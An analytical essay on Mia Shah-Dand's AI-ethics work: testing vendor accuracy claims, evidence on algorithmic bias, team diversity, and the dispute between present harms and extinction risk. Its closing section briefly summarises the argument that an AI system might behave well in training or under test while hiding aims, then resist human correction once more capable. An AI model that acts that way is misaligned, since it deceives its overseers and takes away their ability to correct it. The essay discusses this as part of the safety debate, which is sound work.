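The vendor may have been honest. Perhaps it measured 90% on applicants for office jobs. Or perhaps it counted the software as right whenever it agreed with a human recruiter, so the software could score well by copying the recruiter's mistakes.

The retailer could also choose the wrong product if it relies on a single accuracy figure. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable. Software that rejects everyone would be 90% accurate but useless. Software that finds 80 of the suitable applicants, but also lets through 230 unsuitable ones, would be only 75% accurate, yet it would leave recruiters with 310 applications to read instead of 1,000. Shah-Dand is right to insist on a threshold, but the retailer needs two, one for how many suitable applicants it can accept losing and one for how many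 unsuitable ones its recruiters are willing to read. It should check both for different groups of applicants, since accuracy can vary between them.

If the software passes, Shah-Dand recommends a pilot before the company scales it up. The retailer's recruiters could keep reading every application while the software runs alongside, so that no applicant misses out on a job because of the pilot. The next step is training. Shah-Dand has taught human resources analysts how bias gets into such systems, for example when software penalises people for their zip code, and says many of these routes had never occurred to them.

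Last, the retailer keeps measuring, and repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model. This monitoring is incomplete, because the retailer sees how well its new employees do but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Recruiters can partly make up for this by reading a random sample of rejected applications.

The procedure relies on the buyer, or someone independent, doing the testing. American federal policy is looser. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises a December 2025 White House purchasing memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor testing its own system might report the same 90% again.

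### Vendor hype and results at work

In September 2024, Shah-Dand called AI products "terrible" even from a business point of view, and said clients were abandoning AI projects because they saw no return on their investment. She mentioned industry reports and her own product tests but gave no results from either.

This is out of date as a general verdict on AI. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with AI on advertisements for a think tank. In the February 2026 version of the paper, the teams with AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better images.

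Her advice to judge a product by the business goal has lasted better. Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study of more than 100,000 software developers. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet developers released only 30% more software, which is more fairly compared with the 140% because the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

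A company that counted code would think its developers had more than doubled their output, but one that counted releases would see a much smaller gain. The researchers attribute the difference to the human steps after coding, such as reviewing changes, which stayed the same. This complicates Shah-Dand's proposal, because her center would add another human step. If the center vets each tool once for the whole company, it may save time overall, but if it reviews every use, it could become another bottleneck.

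AI can also harm workers while raising their output. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers. AI made them more productive without reducing their work, and the researchers warned of burnout. A buyer who measures only output would miss that risk, which is another reason to involve human resources.

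Since 2025 Shah-Dand's organisations have paid more attention to whether buyers can hold vendors to account. WAIE+, the expert network she launched that year, scheduled a panel on trust in generative AI vendors for its June 2026 summit. In announcing a September 2026 session, *Aligning AI Sovereignty with Positive Gender Impact*, WAIE+ pointed out that vendors, users and consumers may live under different laws, which makes it hard to pursue anyone for biased or harmful results. It also asked governments and global organisations to assess the impact on women and other marginalised groups. Because of these legal differences, a buyer needs a contract that a court will enforce as well as a good accuracy test.

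### Lighthouse3's commercial interest

Shah-Dand sells much of what she recommends. Her firm, Lighthouse3, trains staff and helps clients choose vendors, write requests for bids and set up governance. Companies need this help more when they distrust AI vendors. She also advises companies to keep measuring performance, and the firm advertises its own software for tracking whether AI delivers the expected results.

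But Lighthouse3 also profits when clients buy AI. On *Startups & SME*, its page for smaller companies, it offers AI automation and customer service assistants, and promises to turn a client's customer service into "a powerhouse of efficiency and satisfaction". The page gives no accuracy figures or benchmarks, so Shah-Dand would have good reason to question a vendor who made the same pitch to one of her clients.

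Shah-Dand built HP's first central social media team, so she has seen how divisions react when headquarters wants to coordinate them. Her three causes of failure probably draw partly on that experience, and someone merely selling centers would have little reason to dwell on them. But she doesn't say what the HP team achieved, and running corporate social media is very different from deciding whether hiring software is safe to use. Her time at HP is good evidence that she knows how to set up a center and who will resist it, but much weaker evidence that a center would prevent harm from AI.

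A company can follow most of Shah-Dand's purchasing steps without hiring her, and her commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it does affect whom a client should trust to do the testing. In 2018 she recommended that one team build an algorithm and another test it. By that rule, a company that buys an AI assistant from Lighthouse3 should ask someone else to test it.

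## Algorithmic bias, who counts as an expert and which harms come first

Shah-Dand wants companies to test AI before they rely on it, but users discovered some of the bias she writes about by accident. Lighthouse3's *All Tech is Trash* (2020) begins with Colin Madland, who was trying to find out why Zoom's virtual background kept cutting off a Black colleague's head. Zoom's software had failed to detect the colleague's face. As people discussed this on Twitter, they noticed that when a picture showed both a white person and a Black person, Twitter's automatic preview centred on the white face.

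One user got this result with photographs of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama. Twitter staff replied that the tool did not detect faces at all, and that tests in 2017 had found no significant bias by ethnicity or gender. The post also repeats a complaint that previews framed men properly but cropped women to the chest. It concludes that people should stop treating such results as separate from the environments where companies build technology.

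A few pairs of photographs can't show how often this happens, because the crop may depend on contrast or background. Twitter's ethics researchers later ran a larger test and found a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people and an 8% difference in favour of women over men, Verdict reported. The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but it was much smaller than their examples suggested. The researchers also found that only about three images in 100 were cropped away from the head, for men and women alike, which doesn't support the complaint about women's bodies.

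In her own 2022 experiment, Shah-Dand typed "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert" into mini DALL·E, a free image generator now called Craiyon, and got fuzzy pictures of white men each time. Women in AI Ethics reprinted her account in its 2024 impact report. She doesn't say how many pictures she got, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

Her result suggests that the generator exaggerated the AI profession's gender imbalance rather than simply copying it. Women make up 30% of the AI workforce, according to Pioneers Post's *Expert Insight* (2024). Craiyon draws nine pictures at a time, and if each had a 30% chance of showing a woman, a set of nine would contain no women only about 4% of the time. "Expert" is the most revealing of her three prompts because it doesn't name a profession dominated by men.

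### Gender Shades and the trouble with averages

Shah-Dand's main evidence of bias is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It began as Buolamwini's master's thesis, according to the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded. The two researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them a wide range of skin tones and fairly even numbers of men and women. They then tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified each face as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

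In her interview with DeepDive, Shah-Dand described the products as facial recognition systems, a term that usually means software that identifies people rather than software that guesses their gender. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST tested 189 identification algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and was much smaller for some of the most accurate.

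The products tested in *Gender Shades* soon improved. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% at IBM, 4% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon's software, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. The 2018 figures are therefore out of date, but the retest is good evidence that companies can fix this kind of bias quickly once an outsider measures it and names them publicly.

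A company may not notice the problem if it looks only at overall accuracy. Suppose software is 94% accurate for a group of 900 people and 54% accurate for a group of 100. It is right for 846 people in the larger group and 54 in the smaller, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A buyer that requires 90% accuracy would accept it, even though the smaller group is a tenth of the total and suffers 46 of the 100 mistakes.

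The average also gives developers a poor incentive. Raising accuracy for the larger group from 94% to 96% would lift the average to 91.8%, while raising it for the smaller group from 54% to 70% would lift the average only to 91.6%. A developer whose bonus depends on the average would therefore gain more by improving accuracy for the group that the software already serves well.

Shah-Dand told DeepDive that software is unacceptable if it is accurate for a dominant group but makes errors for others. The product in this example fails that test, but she doesn't say how large a gap in accuracy she would tolerate. Few systems are equally accurate for every group, so a buyer would have to set a limit.

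### Narrow teams and technical credentials

Shah-Dand traces AI bias to the people who fund and build the technology. In her view, it reflects their values and priorities, and teams with few women or minorities overlook harms to people unlike themselves. The industry keeps its teams narrow by treating engineers and computer scientists as the only real experts. If it accepted other kinds of expertise, its teams would notice more harms and build safer AI.

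Many people in the field share the belief that narrow teams build biased systems. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer at the technology company Wipro, told TechRound that AI reflects the assumptions and priorities of its builders. *Gender Shades* fits this view, since Buolamwini took up the subject after face-detection software failed to detect her face. So does NIST's finding that many algorithms made more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones, while some algorithms developed in Asia did not. NIST suggested that the training data might explain this difference, and a developer in China can easily collect photos of Chinese faces, whoever is on the team.

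Cowgill and colleagues (2020) separated the two explanations in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*. About 400 AI engineers each built an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers randomly varied the training data, incentives and advice they received. Biased data caused most of the bias. Algorithms by women and minority engineers were no less biased than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made them more accurate.

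This partly supports Shah-Dand's argument, but it doesn't support the idea that women build fairer systems. Mixed groups did better because their members made different mistakes. But the engineers worked alone, so the experiment couldn't show whether colleagues would have challenged one another. They also didn't choose what to build. Shah-Dand's point about values and priorities may matter most in that choice, because a team that never thinks of a group's needs won't build anything for that group.

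Her claim about credentials is harder to assess. According to the impact report, women are nearly half of the world's workforce but only a third of the workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A company that recruits only from those fields therefore has fewer women to choose from. This supports her call to recruit more widely, but it is in tension with her complaint that talk of a "pipeline gap" distracts from the women already working in the field. Women's 30% share of AI jobs is close to their share of the technical workforce, so a shortage of women with technical training could explain much of the imbalance. It wouldn't explain why conference organisers overlook the women who do work in AI, or why so few women lead AI companies.

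Adding more women to a team is also different from adding more professions. Buolamwini and Gebru both trained in technical subjects, and *Gender Shades* depended on their ability to build a dataset and measure errors. A company could follow their example by hiring more women engineers without hiring any lawyers or anthropologists. It could also add a profession without adding women, by hiring only male philosophers. Shah-Dand wants both kinds of diversity and often argues for them together, but evidence that one helps doesn't show that the other does.

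The case for involving more professions is strongest when a system predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

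Someone who knew how hospitals treated Black patients could have questioned the use of cost before anyone wrote code. This is why Shah-Dand, in the DeepDive interview, asked companies to include nurses and teachers instead of "parachuting technologists" into hospitals and schools. But the researchers still needed medical records and statistics to prove and measure the bias. A nurse may know that an alert makes no sense on a busy ward but not whether it was tested on enough patients.

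The organisation applies the same idea to the whole field through its six focus areas, which run from the safety of autonomous systems to environmental damage. Each area requires different knowledge, and engineers can't settle most of the questions alone. Yet the impact report's fairness goal is to stop models from amplifying "the biases of their creators", while Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the data.

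In January 2024, the Women in AI Ethics board of advisors published a statement called "Ethics in the age of AI". The board rejects the view of AI ethics as a technological problem for "experts" with the right pedigree and elite credentials, and objects to reducing the subject to good against evil. Because the board signed the statement, it represents the organisation's position, but it closely matches Shah-Dand's own writing.

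The board treats the surge of new AI ethicists with some suspicion. A company that relaxes the old credentials still has to tell a knowledgeable applicant from someone who has just changed a job title. Shah-Dand told DeepDive that the criteria for expertise need updating, but she didn't propose new ones. Companies could ask what harms a person has found or prevented. That would favour Buolamwini over a famous engineer who had never looked for bias, but it would also favour people whose employers had given them the time and data to look.

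### Recognition without power

A woman can appear on a list of experts, speak at a conference and still have no say over what a company releases. The impact report concedes that "a list by itself can't solve" the industry's lack of diversity and that the people in charge have to take part. In the same report, the data educator Ayodele Odubela says people in diverse groups also need to be able to disagree safely. Renee Kuriyan Wittemyer, of the investment company Pivotal Ventures, wants women to lead discussions of AI as well as join them.

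Gebru was well known, but her reputation did not give her control over her own research, let alone over Google's products. She was a leader of Google's ethical AI team when she lost her job in December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The Twitter team that measured the bias in image previews had more success, and Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically. But Elon Musk laid off most of the team after he bought the company in 2022.

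Shah-Dand makes the same point in "I am giving up", her 2024 April Fools' joke. The imaginary white man who will replace her at Women in AI Ethics must have a record of hiring diverse leaders "in secondary positions". He should also have a profile in the New York Times or a similar publication, and a link to a prestigious institution. Experience of the problems he will work on is "a nice-to-have". The joke is about organisations that recruit women and people of colour to show their commitment to diversity but keep the top jobs for others.

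Recognition still has some practical value, because an organiser who can find a qualified woman may invite her, which may lead to a better job. Shah-Dand's more serious remedy is to hire women and fund work led by minorities. Funding would let researchers test products without the manufacturer's permission, though it would not let them stop a launch.

### Present harms and extinction

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google and warned about the technology's dangers. In Women in AI Ethics' *Changing the things we cannot accept*, Shah-Dand complained that reporters had ignored women who lost their jobs for giving earlier warnings, while Hinton had grown rich and risked nothing. Thalen's *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* also compared Hinton's reception with the harassment his female colleagues had faced.

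Shah-Dand wrote that fear sells AI as it sells guns, and called the billionaires' "manufactured angst over imagined existential risks" a marketing ploy. She said none of them intended to stop investing, and added that words like "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility from the people who build AI to the machines.

This is her clearest statement on extinction, and it differs in tone from her earlier work. In 2018 Lighthouse3 opened an article on organisations "saving humanity from the dark side of AI" with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. In her essay on corporate ethics that year, she called the attention to AI ethics "well-deserved", even though it came partly from Hollywood's frightening machines and experts' dire warnings. She complained in the essay that risks were exaggerated but didn't call them imaginary. In the title of another essay, from September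 2023, she called "which humans matter?" the key issue in responsible AI. None of these pieces argues that AI could not cause human extinction.

Her account of motives fits executives who warn about AI while selling it better than it fits Hinton. According to the IET, the British engineering institution, he left Google to speak more freely about the risks, although he also said the company had acted very responsibly. Shah-Dand took his wish to praise Google as a sign that he was still promoting it. But *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he also said he regretted his life's work, which is an unlikely thing for a promoter to say. A warning can also be true when the person giving it profits from it, as when a lock manufacturer warns about burglars.

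Researchers who put extinction first make a better argument than the executives' marketing does. One of them is Nate Soares, a guest of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that companies train AI systems without being able to specify the systems' aims. A system may behave well in training because of aims that would make it act very differently once it had more power. If it were far more capable than people, it could stop them from correcting it.

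Buolamwini and Gebru could measure a harm that had already happened, and the companies then reduced it. On this view, nobody could do that after an extinction, so the work to prevent one has to come first, even if the chance is small. The argument is weak because nobody can measure that chance in the way Buolamwini measured error rates. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see no reason to take money from people AI is harming now. Shah-Dand's word "imagined" suggests that she thought so in 2023, but she didn't explain why.

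The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms doesn't depend on that estimate. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) made this complaint about a government meeting devoted to the misuse of powerful AI and the loss of control over it. The linguist Emily Bender was still making it in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), which quoted her on environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

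Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. Readers can worry about both at once, but summits have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so the experiments don't show that governments and funders avoid a trade-off between the two.

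The disagreement isn't simply between AI ethics and AI safety, or between women and men. Foyster (2025) reported in *Dr. Catriona Wallace on AI's Existential Risks* that Wallace, a well-known figure in AI ethics, calls AI the greatest existential risk humanity faces. Shah-Dand's six focus areas include autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial agents, which also concern people who fear a catastrophe.

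By her interview for the 2025 DeepFest conference, Shah-Dand was more worried about tools that help people abuse women online, and about generative AI drawing attention away from ethics. She didn't mention extinction. She recommended the work of Gebru, Safiya Noble and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Hanna remains scornful of talk about extinction. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), she and her co-host, Bender, criticise a panel on existential risk held by Senator Bernie Sanders. Shah-Dand's recommendation doesn't commit her to Hanna's view of Sanders.

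Like Shah-Dand, the physicist Max Tegmark, a member of that panel, would make companies show that a product is safe before they sell it. He complains in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) that AI companies face lighter rules than drug companies, and she has compared AI to a car without seat belts. But they would need different tests. Comparing error rates by race and gender could reveal that hiring software is unfair, but not whether a much more powerful system was behaving well only because it was being tested.
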